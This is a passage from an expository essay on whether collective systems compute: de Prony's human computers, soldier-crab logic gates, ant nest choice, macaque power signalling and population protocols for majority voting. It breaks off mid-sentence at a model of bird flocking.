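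Addition was enough because of the *method of differences*. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences increase by 2 each time. The next difference is therefore 7 + 2 = 9, and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Taking differences repeatedly eventually gives a constant for any polynomial, and a polynomial can approximate a logarithm very closely over a short stretch. Charles Babbage later designed his Difference Engine to do the same kind of addition with gears. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney count it as a computer even though it could do nothing else.

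The users of de Prony's organisation were the people who set the problem and read the finished columns as logarithms. Someone in the third group could fill in a sheet perfectly without knowing what the numbers were for. Horsman and colleagues say that human computers in general carried out the computation without being its representational entities. But Stepney and Kendon also treat mental arithmetic as computing, with the person as both user and computer. A member of the third group was therefore the user of many small additions and also part of the machinery of a much larger computation.

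Some online games have a similar structure. Players solve puzzles that help scientists improve circuits for quantum computers or study the genes of ash trees. The players don't need to know how their moves encode the problem. Horsman and colleagues add that an AI program could set up such a game. The AI would then be the user, and the human players would be part of its computer.

### Logic gates made from crabs

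*Robust Soldier Crab Ball Gate* (Gunji, Nishiyama and Adamatzky, 2012) describes logic gates built from soldier crabs, which live in large swarms on tropical lagoons. Unlike de Prony's workers, the crabs did not know they were calculating; they were only running away. In a corridor, a swarm tends to keep together and follow the wall. When two swarms collide, they tend to merge and continue in a direction between their earlier ones. The experimenters used this behaviour to build an AND gate, which should output 1 only if both inputs are 1.

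The gate has two entrances, *x* and *y*, and three exits. A swarm at an entrance stands for 1 and an empty entrance for 0. A swarm that enters alone should cross to the exit on the far side. If two swarms enter, they should collide, merge and leave by the middle exit, which stands for *x* AND *y*. Both this gate and an OR gate worked every time in simulations without outside disturbance, but the team did not build the OR gate for real crabs.

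For the real gate, the experimenters built corridors of acrylic plastic with a cork floor. They let the crabs settle for about two minutes, then raised a plate to frighten them forward, because soldier crabs flee from shadows that might be birds. Each trial used 40 crabs, with all of them at one entrance when only one input was 1, or 20 at each entrance when both inputs were 1. The experimenters read the output by comparing the numbers of crabs at the two side exits. The output was 0 if these numbers differed by more than four, and 1 otherwise.

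| Input (*x*, *y*) | Correct output | Success rate over 21 trials |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.81 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.52 |

Gunji and colleagues call the work preliminary and the performance "not bad". The crabs were right about 70% of the time, averaged over the three inputs. A broken gate that always gave 0 would have been right on two of the three inputs, or 67%. Only the input (1, 1) distinguishes an AND gate from this broken one, and the crabs got it right about half the time.

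The reading rule has weaknesses too. It ignores the middle exit, so two swarms that passed through each other and left by opposite sides in equal numbers would count as a correct 1. An empty gate, with no crabs at either side exit, would also count as 1, although 0 AND 0 is 0.

The experimenters were clearly the users here, since they chose what a swarm stood for, placed the crabs and read the exits, while the crabs fled from a shadow. But the real crabs were not reliable enough. In the 2014 paper, Horsman and colleagues say that without confidence that the diagram commutes, people working with an unusual device are experimenting on it or engineering it, and are not yet computing with it. By that standard, the real crabs were the subject of an experiment, though the simulated swarms came much closer to being a computer.

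### Who reads the colony's answer?

When an ant colony chooses a nest, nobody outside the colony has asked it to. The example of the bacterium suggests that the colony is its own user. Scouts inspect the sites and turn the quality of each into signals, which pass between ants and lead the colony to move, without any single ant having to know the answer.

The signals would probably pass the arbitrariness test, since some ants recruit nestmates with scent, others lead them along, and honeybees looking for a new home dance. If ants merely stopped walking wherever it was dark, they would pile up in the darker cavity without signalling to each other. Each ant might still compute something in its own head, but the group would have no answer to read and, as with the leaf, no reader.

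Each ant may also count as a reader, though of a smaller computation. An ant that responds to a nestmate's signal is decoding it. In some species, a scout reads a fact about the group when it changes its behaviour after meeting enough nestmates at a site. It uses the other ants somewhat as de Prony's planners used their workers, except that every scout can be planner and worker at once. But the scout learns only that many ants have come to the site, not that the site is the better one.

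What counts as a mistake depends partly on who uses the answer. In about 32% of runs, the five scouts follow a mistaken majority. Their answer is then right for a scout who needs to know which site most of them favour, but wrong for a colony that needs the better site. An engineer could look up the specification to check whether that error rate is within the tolerance ε, but a colony has no specification. In their 2017 chapter, Horsman and colleagues allow evolution to take the place of engineers' testing, so ε would presumably depend on how much a wrong choice harms the colony.

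The colony seems the best of the three candidates, provided that signals between ants determine the choice. Even so, biologists would have to work out what its question is. Stepney and Kendon point out that the user's problem in their diagrams is a researcher's model of the user and may be wrong. For example, biologists could assume the question is "Which nest is better?" when the colony mainly needs to get under cover quickly.

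### Should computing need a user at all?

Many people would say that a scientific account of computing should not make it depend on anyone's point of view, just as a stone's weight does not depend on who lifts it. Gualtiero Piccinini includes objectivity among six requirements for any account of physical computing. In *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, Fletcher (2018) found that abstraction/representation (AR) theory did not clearly meet some of the six, and proposed a modified version called Agential AR theory.

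Horsman and colleagues reply that the presence of a user is an objective fact. An observer can hypothesize that a student with a calculator is entering a problem and reading off the result, and can then test that hypothesis. If two observers disagree, one of them is wrong. Similarly, biologists in the 1960s debated whether the honeybee's waggle dance carried information, but the question still had a factual answer.

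Dehghani and Caterina raise a different worry, that the theory could allow the same arbitrary mappings that make Putnam's rock count as computing. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney reply that in such cases the answer comes entirely from the mapping, as when someone "reads" a broken clock by first checking another one.

These replies answer the charge that computing becomes subjective, but computing still depends on a user, as Horsman and colleagues openly accept. They say that Egyptian hieroglyphs communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read them, although they could have. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of two boxes lets in less light, decides in advance to take an ant colony's choice as the answer, and releases the ants. On this view, the biologist is computing with the colony. But if the biologist forgets to come back and look, no computation takes place, which is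 odd because every ant does exactly what it would have done otherwise.

Anderson and Piccinini avoid this result because they require a possible user only for "strong" descriptions, not for robust ones. Their account suits a biologist who wants to explain how the scouts reach agreement, since the signals work the same way whether or not anyone reads the outcome. It is less helpful for deciding whether being right 68% of the time is good enough, because that depends on what the colony stands to lose.

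## Computing as adaptive problem solving

Jessica Flack, David Krakauer and their colleagues define computing partly by what a group stands to gain or lose. In *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits*, Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2014) treat a property of a whole group as the output of a computation if its value affects how the group or its members fare, if it results from a coordinated series of interactions between members who follow strategies, and if it settles down within a biologically relevant time. The shape of a crystal is not an output in this sense, because atoms have no strategies and do not fare well or badly.

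Flack told Quanta Magazine that the members of such a group are noisy processors of noisy signals and that their interests only partly overlap. Each member sees only part of the world and makes mistakes, but it can still estimate *regularities*, which are patterns that last long enough to be worth acting on, such as which opponents usually win. The members' estimates combine into a slowly changing property of the group, which the members then take into account when they decide what to do.

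This is coarse-graining done by the animals themselves. By contrast, an observer who counts how many of the five scouts favour north is simplifying for convenience, and the scouts may know nothing about the count. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, calls simplifications that the members of a system make and use *endogenous coarse-graining*. In a talk summarised in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), she argued that the connection between fine and coarse descriptions is central to understanding the computation behind collective intelligence.

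### How macaques establish who has power

Flack has most closely studied a colony of pigtailed macaques at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. The colony had 84 animals, 48 of them adults or subadults. In *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, Flack (2012) uses 156 hours of observation from 1998 to trace how power arose among those 48.

Size, experience and allies make one animal likely to win a fight against another, but fatigue or a recent success can reverse the result of a single fight. Flack observed fights in 761 pairs of animals, and the result changed from one fight to the next 292 times, for instance from a win to a draw. An animal that judged an opponent by their last fight would therefore sometimes misjudge it.

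Once one member of a pair has lost often enough, it begins to bare its teeth silently at the other when they meet peacefully. Flack interprets this as a simple contract in which the signaller accepts the subordinate role and agrees to give way in future. During a fight, the same display means only that the animal is about to withdraw. After the peaceful signal, the two animals fight less and get on better. They still fight occasionally, which gives the weaker one a chance to reverse the relationship if it grows stronger.

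Flack saw 704 pairs exchange the peaceful signal, and its direction reversed in only two. Reversals were rare partly because she had chosen a stable period, in which none changed any animal's power score. But fight results kept fluctuating during those months, so the signal was still the steadier guide to who would win.

The signals form a network, with an arrow from each signaller to its receivers. Flack defines an animal's power as how much the group agrees that it can use force successfully. She estimates power by multiplying the number of signals the animal receives by the number of animals that send them. Broad agreement therefore adds much more to the score than repeated signals from one very submissive companion. For example, 30 signals from ten animals give a score of 300, while 30 signals from two animals give 60.

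In this group, a few animals scored far above the rest. This affected later fights, because a very powerful animal can step into a quarrel between others at almost no risk to itself, since hardly any animal challenges it. Flack calls this *policing*. When researchers temporarily prevented the policing animals from intervening, social interactions became more harmful to the group, the animals put less effort into their allies, and their networks became more cliquish.

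The experiment shows that policing matters to the whole group. It is weaker evidence that the macaques read the power structure, because it removed the policing but did not change the signals. Flack's data suggest that animals can roughly estimate their own power and how it compares with others', but in 2012 she and her colleagues were still investigating how the animals might do this.

### Seven elements

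At the 2021 workshop where Flack distinguished collective computation from related concepts, she also listed seven elements that a description of a group's problem solving has to specify. Millhouse and colleagues briefly explain each one. Flack's papers on the macaques contain most of the information needed to specify these elements for that group.

| Element | What it specifies | In the macaque group |
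|---|---|---|
| Environment | What the surroundings fix | Differences in fighting ability |
| Input | What the group can respond to | Wins, losses and draws in fights |
| Output | What the members produce in aggregate | The distribution of power |
| Task | The problem that the output solves | Predicting what a conflict will cost |
| Circuit | The parts and how they are organised | 48 animals and the signals between them |
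| Algorithm | The process that produces a solution | Fight, remember, signal after enough losses, judge power from the signals |
| Termination criteria | How the group determines that it has a solution | For a pair, enough losses to trigger the signal; for the group, scores that have stopped changing |

The list is useful partly because it shows where a description is vague. For instance, Lee and colleagues count the animals that carry out the strategies as the input, whereas the table lists them as part of the circuit. The termination criteria are also hard to define for the whole group. A pair decides at a definite moment, but fighting in the group never quite stops, and no macaque checks whether the whole group's scores have settled.

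The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that living systems fit the pattern of taking an input, producing an output and stopping. In *Biological Computation* (Mitchell, 2010), she describes their information processing as ongoing, inexact and massively parallel. For any system that might compute, she asks how it represents information, how it reads and writes that information, how it processes it, and how the information acquires a function or meaning.

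Mitchell's example is how harvester ants divide up work, which the biologist Deborah Gordon has studied. An ant can tell what job another ant is doing from the chemicals on its body. If something damages the nest, more ants turn to repairs, so an ant elsewhere meets repairers more often. The rate of these meetings represents the state of the colony, and an ant reads it by walking around and bumping into others. The ant processes this information by comparing rates and may then change jobs, which alters the rates that other ants experience.

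For the macaques, the direction of the signals represents who is likely to win a fight. An animal writes this information by baring its teeth and reads it by keeping track of who has signalled to it. Mitchell's last question, how the information acquires meaning, is the hardest for both species. A laptop's users supply the meaning of what it does. For the ants, Mitchell points to the colony's advantage in having enough workers on each job, but she adds that it is generally difficult to define formally what function such a collective computes.

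Piccinini gives function a stricter role. In his mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism and computing is one of its functions. A function is roughly a regular contribution to a goal such as an organism's survival. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, even though doctors find the noise informative.

On this view, the information in the macaques' combined signals must also serve a function. The evidence for a function is strongest for pairs, since a signal saves both animals a fight. That benefit could keep the signal in use even if no macaque took account of signals from several others. The power structure would then be more like the sound of a heartbeat, which is a by-product of pumping blood. The best evidence against this possibility is policing, because an animal that steps into others' fights needs some idea of how the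 whole group regards it.

### Coarse-graining as downward causation

If macaques adjust their behaviour to the power structure, then a property of the group is affecting its members. Philosophers call this *downward causation*, and many distrust it. They argue that the members' behaviour produces the power structure, which can't cause anything by itself. Flack answers that the effect happens through the macaques. Each animal perceives or estimates the power structure and acts on its estimate, so no separate group-level force is needed.

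She distinguishes a weak form, *apparent* downward causation, from a strong one, *effective* downward causation. In the weak form, at least some members adjust to their estimates of a group property, and these estimates may be wrong or inconsistent with one another. The strong form requires a property that helps predict what the system will do and withstands small disturbances. Nearly all members must also use estimates of this property and largely agree on them. As their estimates converge, the mutual information between their behaviour and the property should rise.

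Coarse-graining helps the members in two ways. An animal that has signalled to an opponent can in principle forget the fights that led to the signal, because the signal summarises them. The summary also averages over many fights, which removes much of the luck in each one. Flack points out that coarse-graining leaves the animal better informed about what to do, even though it discards detail.

Conditional mutual information can help distinguish how much of the power structure reflects real differences between the animals from how much the group creates. In Flack's notation, *E* is the state of the environment, *M* is the behaviour of the members and *S* is the group property. The conditional mutual information *I*(*S*;*M*|*E*) is how much someone who already knows *E* would learn about *S* from the members' behaviour. If power followed fighting ability exactly, this quantity would be zero,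 because anyone who knew the abilities would already know the power scores. Flack expects it to be well above zero for power, and also for share prices, which are only loosely tied to what a firm is worth.

Flack proposes that a rise in this quantity over time indicates that a new level of organisation is forming. It could also indicate a shared delusion. In a speculative bubble, an observer can learn a great deal about the price from traders' behaviour that they could not learn from the firm's real value. Flack recognises that interactions can produce group properties with little relation to what they should summarise, so she also recommends comparing *S* with the value that an observer with perfect information would calculate.

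### Why conflicts of interest can improve the answer

A macaque would rather be dominant than subordinate, whatever its ability, so every animal has a motive to deny that it is the weaker one. In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2018) built a mathematical model of how power forms. They found that such conflicts can make the result more accurate, to the benefit of all the animals, even though the motive to deny weakness looks like a source of error.

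In the first stage of the model, pairs of animals gather information about their fighting abilities and decide who will be subordinate. Brush, Krakauer and Flack adapted the *leaky integrator*, a model that neuroscientists use for decisions. In its simplest form, a running total *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *s* − *x* + noise,

where *s* is the incoming evidence. The term −*x* is the leak, which makes old evidence fade. A decision occurs when *x* reaches a threshold. The original model has one decision maker, and Brush, Krakauer and Flack extended it with game theory to several animals whose decisions affect one another.

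In the second stage, a rule combines the decisions of all the pairs into a power structure. The three researchers tested alternative rules, a subject they had explored in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State* (2013). Some rules use only the signals an animal receives directly, and are based on the number of senders and how evenly the signals are spread among them. Others use the wider network, so that a signal from a powerful animal counts for more, much as some search engines give more weight to a link from a popular page.

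Brush, Krakauer and Flack measured accuracy as the mutual information between the resulting power structure and the animals' true fighting abilities. According to *How living systems compute solutions to problems* (2018), the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the work, the group reaches an accurate result as long as its members don't want to be subordinate.

The likely reason is that a reluctant animal collects more evidence before it gives in. Suppose the better fighter of a pair wins each fight with probability 0.6, and an animal concedes once its losses exceed its wins by a fixed margin. With a margin of one, the weaker animal concedes in 60% of pairs, after a single fight. With a margin of three, it concedes in 77% of pairs, after about eight fights on average. With a margin of five, it concedes in 88%, after about 19 fights. Greater reluctance therefore makes the signals more reliable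 but requires more fights.

The group can also adjust that cost. In the 2018 model, changing the cost of waiting for a decision changes the power structure. According to the announcement, how aggressively the animals fight affects how many of them become exceptionally powerful. Earlier work by Krakauer and Flack suggested that three or four such animals is a good number for the group.

These results depend on knowing the true abilities, which a modeller can set but nobody can observe directly in living macaques. The accuracy measure, mutual information, also has a weakness as a test of problem solving, because it would be just as high if the power structure reliably gave the most power to the worst fighters. An observer could still work out the abilities from who held power.

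### Gathering and consensus in neurons

If the leaky integrator describes both monkeys and neurons, the two may have more in common. *Dual Coding Theory Explains Biphasic Collective Computation in Neural Decision-Making* (Daniels, Flack and Krakauer, 2017) analyses recordings from one macaque's prefrontal cortex over 1,778 trials. In each trial the monkey watched dots on a screen, many of them moving at random, and had to judge whether the rest were drifting left or right. After a delay a cue appeared, and the monkey looked towards the side it had chosen. The electrodes recorded 169 units, each made up of one or a few neurons.

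At the moment of the cue, no single unit carried more than 0.1 bits of information about the coming choice, but a weighted sum of all the units predicted the choice in over 80% of trials not used to set the weights. About 20 units were enough to predict it nearly as well. Around the time the monkey moved its eyes, one or two units were enough for an almost perfect prediction.

Daniels and colleagues conclude that the neurons first gather information slowly, with the information spread over many cells, and then quickly reach a consensus that many cells each carry individually. They reproduced these two phases in a model whose neurons excite one another weakly before the cue and more strongly after it. When the excitation was strong from the start, the simulated neurons reached a consensus too soon and made more mistakes when the dots were hard to judge.

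The five scouts show the same change on a smaller scale. Under majority rule, one scout's first opinion matches the group's eventual choice about 70% of the time, so a reliable prediction requires asking all five. Once they have finished signalling, asking any one of them is enough. Consensus allows all five to act on the choice, but it doesn't make the choice any better. The group is right 68% of the time both once all five have voted and once they have all heard the result.

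This pattern may not be a general feature of collective computation, as Daniels and colleagues propose it is. In the experiment, the researchers decided when the cue appeared, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the clean break between the two phases may result from this timing. Macaques in a social group gather information and form a consensus at the same time, though at different speeds. The recorded neurons also may not have made the decision. They carried very little information about how clearly the dots were moving and a great deal about the coming eye movement, as they would if they were passing on a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Daniels and colleagues reply that in their model, a sample of the neurons that do make the decision looks much the same.

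### Spider monkeys and fruit

Flack and Krakauer's collaborators studied how spider monkeys in the forest of Punta Laguna, Mexico, spread out over fruiting trees. Unlike the macaques' task, which concerns other macaques, this problem lies outside the group. Spider monkeys travel in subgroups that keep splitting and merging. A large subgroup can exhaust a small tree, so it would help if subgroups grew when fruit was plentiful and shrank when it was scarce.

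Ramos-Fernandez, Smith Aguilar and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics*, used two years of records on 47 known animals. Observers followed one subgroup at a time and noted every 20 minutes who was in it, which produced 5,780 scans. To infer the monkeys' strategies from these lists, the researchers used a method from DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, which was first applied to macaque fights. For each pair of monkeys A and B they calculated

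Δ*P*(A→B) = [*N*(B next | A now) − *N*ₙᵤₗₗ] / *N*(A),

where *N*(A) is the number of scans that include A, *N*(B next | A now) is how often B appears in the scan after one with A in it, and *N*ₙᵤₗₗ is the average of that count over 1,000 random shufflings of the data. Suppose A appears in 100 scans, B is there in the next scan 60 times, and shuffling gives 45. Then Δ*P* is 0.15, which suggests that A's presence makes B more likely to stay or join. The team did the same for A's absence and kept only the values that stood out from the shuffled data.

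These values are the connections of a circuit. In a simulation, each monkey adds up the influences on it from those who are present and those who are absent. If the total exceeds a threshold *U*, the monkey is in the subgroup at the next scan. If the total is below a second, negative threshold, the monkey is out of the subgroup. Between the two thresholds, its status stays the same. Each choice of thresholds is a hypothesis about how much social influence it takes to make a monkey join or leave.

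Circuits with *U* at 0.4 or above reproduced the observed range of subgroup sizes. Most single influences were below 0.05, so Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues infer that a monkey takes many companions into account before it decides. But the sizes could also match because few simulated monkeys move. Each simulated sequence began with a subgroup that observers had recorded, and when *U* is high few monkeys ever reach the threshold, so most stay where they were and the sizes barely change. This would explain why all the thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 fitted about equally well.

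Something other than social influence might also cause a high Δ*P*. If A and B like the same figs, B will tend to be around after A whether or not it pays attention to A. Shuffling corrects for some monkeys being more sociable than others, but it may not correct for two monkeys preferring the same trees.

The team then compared the subgroups with the food supply. Every two weeks for a year, they checked which of 487 trees in a one-hectare plot were in fruit, and they weighted each tree by trunk thickness to produce a food index. They used transfer entropy to measure how much this index helped predict the next subgroup size, beyond what earlier sizes already predicted. The transfer entropy was 0.036 nats, or about 0.05 bits, for the real monkeys, and higher for artificially tuned circuits with *U* between 0.01 and 0.4.

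Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the monkeys are under some constraint or are still learning how best to combine their information. They also warn that the difference could be spurious. At low thresholds the simulated subgroups converge on a constant size, and the food index is constant within each two-week period, so the two can match because neither is changing. Those circuits also produced too many large subgroups. Transfer entropy is higher when food better predicts subgroup size, whatever that size is, so it could also be high if monkeys crowded together whenever fruit ran short. A higher score therefore does not show that the tuned monkeys would eat better.

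### Where does the task come from?

If biologists define a group's task as whatever they observe it doing, every group solves its problem perfectly. The spider monkey study avoids this by choosing the task in advance, because earlier studies had found a weak tendency for subgroups to be larger when food was abundant. It found that the observed behaviour fell short. However, it attributes the shortfall to constraint, slow adaptation, noisy data or other influences on subgroup size, and with so many explanations available, hardly any result could show that the task was wrong. A stricter test would specify beforehand how poor a match would count against the chosen task.

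Evolution offers another way to determine the task. Hein and colleagues modelled fish that search for patches of food, and *Computing in fish schools*, a commentary on their work, explains why the model produces groups that find food better than lone fish. Fish attracted to a feeding crowd reach the food without sensing it themselves, so they do better than fish that ignore their neighbours. Selection acts only on individuals, but by tuning the distance over which they respond to one another, it gives the school an ability that no fish has alone.

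This would largely meet Piccinini's requirement, because the school's ability to find food helps explain why the fish behave as they do. In the model, though, the task is clear because the modellers decided what counts as success. According to the commentary, a key challenge is to compare the evolved fish with measurements from real ones.

Experiments can help where the evolutionary history is unknown. Stopping the macaques' policing showed what policing does for the group. Researchers could test the power structure in a similar way by changing the signals without changing fighting ability, then checking whether animals misjudged the harm they would suffer in later conflicts. They probably couldn't fake a macaque's bared teeth, but they could do this with robots or with ants that respond to artificial scents.

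Even when we know a group's task and its output, we may not know what algorithm the group uses. Lee and colleagues treated the distribution of fight sizes among captive macaques as an output and found that many different settings of one circuit produced the same distribution.

### Does a badly adapted group compute?

Suppose the most powerful macaque is injured overnight. The others keep baring their teeth at it, so for a while the power structure is wrong. The group still seems to be computing, since the animals are behaving as they did before and new fights will eventually correct the signals. Flack describes a trade-off in which power has to change slowly enough for the animals to rely on it, but fast enough to keep up with changes in ability.

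A stranger case would be a group in which every young macaque bares its teeth for life at whichever animal it happens to meet first. The resulting scores would be stable, come from interactions under a strategy, and affect how the animals fared. They would therefore meet Lee and colleagues' conditions, but they would carry no information about fighting ability. The group would fail completely if the task were to identify the best fighters, but it might do well if the task were to avoid fights, just as drivers avoid collisions by all keeping to the left.

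Flack allows that a group's output may not suit its environment, but for a new level of organisation she asks that members' estimates be good enough to be useful, and she leaves open how good that is. Requiring success from every group that computes would exclude too many groups. *Beyond collective intelligence* points to several reasons why collectives sometimes miss seemingly obvious solutions: they depend on past choices, they are short-sighted, and no process optimises what they do.

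It seems better to let adaptation define the problem, and so what counts as a mistake, without requiring the group to get the answer right. On this view, the five scouts still compute in the 32% of runs in which majority rule takes them to the worse site. Scouts that copy one another at random are harder to classify. They also reach a stable agreement that matters to them, but they choose the better site only as often as a single scout would, so the only benefit of their signalling is that they end up in the same nest. Staying together may still be the larger part of the problem for an ant that cannot survive without its colony.

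## Computing as running an algorithm with a proven result

To find out whether the five scouts compute, a theoretical computer scientist would first write down a problem, such as "finish with every scout favouring the site that had more votes at the start". They would then specify the rules each scout follows and prove that scouts who follow them always solve the problem. A complete analysis also covers how long the group takes, how much each member has to remember and how much the members have to tell one another.

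By this standard, "every scout adopts the majority opinion" only restates the problem, because no scout can see all five votes at once. The hard part is finding out what the majority is when each scout meets the others one at a time. A *distributed algorithm* is a set of rules that each member can follow using only what it senses and remembers.

### Voting in chance meetings

In *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues study one of the simplest settings for such proofs. A *population protocol* consists of a small, fixed set of states, a table that gives the new states of any two agents that meet, and a rule for reading an answer from each agent's state. The agents are identical, cannot recognise one another and do not know how many they are.

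The agents do not choose whom they meet, but the meetings must be *fair*. Roughly, if the group keeps having the chance to reach some arrangement of states, it must eventually do so. Meetings between randomly chosen pairs are fair with probability 1. A protocol *stably computes* an answer if every fair run leads to a point where all agents give the correct answer and no further meetings could change it.

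Four states are enough for majority. A scout in state A favours north and still holds its original vote, while a scout in state a favours north but has no vote. B and b mean the same for south. Three rules change states, and all other meetings leave both scouts as they were:

- A + B → a + b (opposite votes cancel)
- A + b → A + a (a northern vote converts a scout that has no vote)
- B + a → B + b (a southern vote does the same)

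Suppose scouts 1, 2 and 3 start out for north and scouts 4 and 5 for south. One possible run goes as follows.

| Meeting | Scouts 1 to 5 afterwards | Favouring north |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A A A B B | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | a A A b B | 3 |
| 5 and 1 | b A A b B | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | b a A b b | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | a a A b b | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | a a A a b | 4 |
| 3 and 5 | a a A a a | 5 |

Halfway through, most of the scouts favour south, so an observer who polled them then would predict the wrong result. The run still has to end with every scout favouring north. Only the first rule changes the number of votes, and it removes one from each side, so north's lead in votes stays at 3 − 2 = 1. While south has a vote left, north has at least two, and fairness ensures that opposite votes eventually meet. After two cancellations south has no votes, so the third rule can no longer apply and no scout can switch to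 south. North's remaining vote eventually meets and converts every scout that still favours south. The argument works for any number of scouts unless the vote is tied.

The proof also helps with finding a decoding. Wolpert and Korbel's emulation condition holds if an observer decodes the group's state by comparing the numbers of As and Bs, because north always leads by one. It fails if the observer uses the site most scouts currently favour, because that changes partway through the run.

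If the vote is tied, all the votes cancel and the scouts may never agree. Esparza (2021), in *Population Protocols*, analyses a version with a fourth rule, a + b → a + a in the scouts' notation, which settles ties in favour of north. This rule can also convert scouts to north when south has the majority, so progress towards the right answer is no longer steady. Esparza proves the result by showing only that, from every arrangement the group can reach, some series of meetings leads closer to the right answer. The group has finitely many arrangements, so with random meetings such a series eventually occurs.

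Esparza reports that the first design of a protocol is hardly ever correct. He and his colleagues built a program, Peregrine, that finds proofs covering groups of every size, and it handles this majority protocol in seconds. Another method works for every protocol, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### A faster vote that can go wrong

*Determining Majority in Networks with Local Interactions and very Small Local Memory* (Mertzios, Nikoletseas and colleagues, 2014) proves that no protocol with three states always gets the majority right, so the scouts could not always find the majority with only three states. With three states and two possible answers, one answer must belong to a single state. Suppose that answer is north, and call the state N.

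Suppose one group of five scouts is split 3–2 for north and another is split 4–1. Both must end with all five scouts in N. If two scouts that favour south join each group at the start, the splits become 3–4 and 4–3. By chance, the newcomers may meet nobody until the first five have finished. Both groups then reach the same arrangement, with five scouts in N and two newcomers who have met nobody. From there the protocol cannot treat the groups differently, although the right answer is south for the first group and north for the second.

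Three states do allow a protocol that usually identifies the majority correctly. In *A Simple Population Protocol for Fast Robust Approximate Majority*, Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat describe one in which each agent favours one of two options or is undecided. In each meeting, one agent speaks and the other listens. A listener who favours the opposite option becomes undecided, and an undecided listener adopts the speaker's option. The speaker never changes, and an undecided speaker has no effect. Both sides lose equally many supporters to disagreements on average, but undecided agents are more likely to meet someone from the majority, so the majority tends to grow.

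With high probability, *n* agents agree after on the order of *n* log *n* meetings. They are also very likely to choose the initial majority if its lead is large compared with √*n* · log *n*. *An Almost Tight Lower Bound for Plurality Consensus with Undecided State Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual requirement as a slightly smaller lead, of order √(*n* log *n*). A lead of a few dozen among 10,000 agents is too small to meet either condition.

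For five scouts split 3–2, the three-state protocol ends with the majority's site in 11 out of 16 runs, or about 69%, while the four-state protocol always does. If each scout is right 60% of the time, the three-state group picks the better site about 64% of the time, compared with 68% under majority rule. Accepting these errors saves the five scouts no time, because both protocols take between 20 and 21 random meetings on average.

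The difference in speed appears in large groups with close votes. Suppose 10,001 agents run the four-state protocol and north leads by one. When two northern votes and one southern vote remain, it takes about 25 million random meetings on average, or 2,500 per agent, before agents with opposite votes meet again. The three-state protocol finishes far sooner, but when the lead is this narrow, its answer is right only slightly more than half the time.

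With more memory, a group can be both fast and right. In *A time and space optimal stable population protocol solving exact majority* (2021), Doty, Eftekhari and colleagues give each agent a weight of +1 or −1 for its initial opinion. Equal and opposite weights cancel. An agent that still has weight can also give half of it to an agent that has none, so more agents can take part in the remaining cancellations while the total stays the same. In a group of *n* agents, each agent needs on the order of log *n* states, and the group needs on the order of *n* log *n* meetings.

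To always be right, the four-state protocol also needs every agent to follow the rules. A single scout that kept presenting itself as a fresh southern vote could cancel all the northern votes, one after another. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat prove that their three-state protocol tolerates such impostors if there are few of them compared with √*n* and the initial lead is large enough. Because real animals misread signals, biologists might expect them to use something closer to the three-state protocol, even though it is less accurate.

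A protocol's result can also depend on which agents can meet. Mertzios and colleagues describe networks on which the three-state protocol very probably settles on the minority's choice, even when the minority has only about log *n* members. Their own four-state protocol lets a vote move from one agent to another, and it gives the correct answer on every connected network. Ants that share a chamber in a nest meet more often than others, so a result for random meetings may not apply to them.

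### Questions that a population protocol can answer

Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues settled exactly which questions the basic model can answer when every pair of agents can meet. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no question about the starting numbers, such as whether more scouts favour north. The predicates that population protocols stably compute are exactly the *semilinear* ones. These are the questions that "and", "or" and "not" can build from two kinds of condition:

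- a weighted sum of the numbers is at least some fixed value;
- a weighted sum leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed number.

Majority is semilinear because north wins when *A* − *B* ≥ 1, where *A* and *B* are the numbers of votes for north and south. Whether north leads by more than 7 to 5 is also semilinear, because the condition is 5*A* − 7*B* ≥ 1. But no population protocol can always correctly decide whether the ratio of northern to southern votes exceeds √2, which is only slightly more than 7/5. Nor can any protocol always correctly decide whether the number of northern votes is prime, or whether it is a perfect square.

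Part of a group can run the protocol by itself, because agents cannot detect whether there are others they have not yet met. This property appeared in the argument about three states, and the theorem also depends on it.

A group can answer fewer questions when its agents communicate in a more limited way. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues prove that if agents can only observe one another without affecting the agent observed, the group can count only up to a fixed limit. It can determine whether at least 20 agents favour north, but not always which of two opinions is more common. The three-state protocol uses only this kind of observation, so it cannot be right every time.

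The theorem also requires each agent's number of states to stay fixed as the group grows. Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and Stachowiak (2026), in *Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols*, let the number of states grow slowly, as a power of log *n*. Such a group can run a wide class of programs written for a standard model of an ordinary computer. For example, it can multiply two of its starting numbers, which no group with fixed memory can do. It always reaches the right answer eventually, usually after a number of meetings per agent that is also a power of log *n*.

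The theorem excludes less for real colonies, because their size is limited. If a colony never has more than 200 ants, every question about their numbers is semilinear, because a finite list of cases can specify the answer. In practice, whether the ants can work it out depends on whether they have enough memory and time.

### Flocks and search parties

Bernard Chazelle, a computer scientist at Princeton, has proposed using algorithms to study living groups much as physicists use equations. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Collective Behavior* (2014), he argues that *natural algorithms* suit biology because animals, unlike particles, can each follow different rules. In his models, one rule determines whom an agent listens to and another determines how it responds. The two affect each other, since agents that move may end up with different neighbours.

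In his model of a flock, bird *k* has position *x*ₖ and velocity *v*ₖ. Its neighbours *N*ₖ are all the birds within a fixed distance, including itself. At each step every bird takes the average velocity of its neighbours and then moves:

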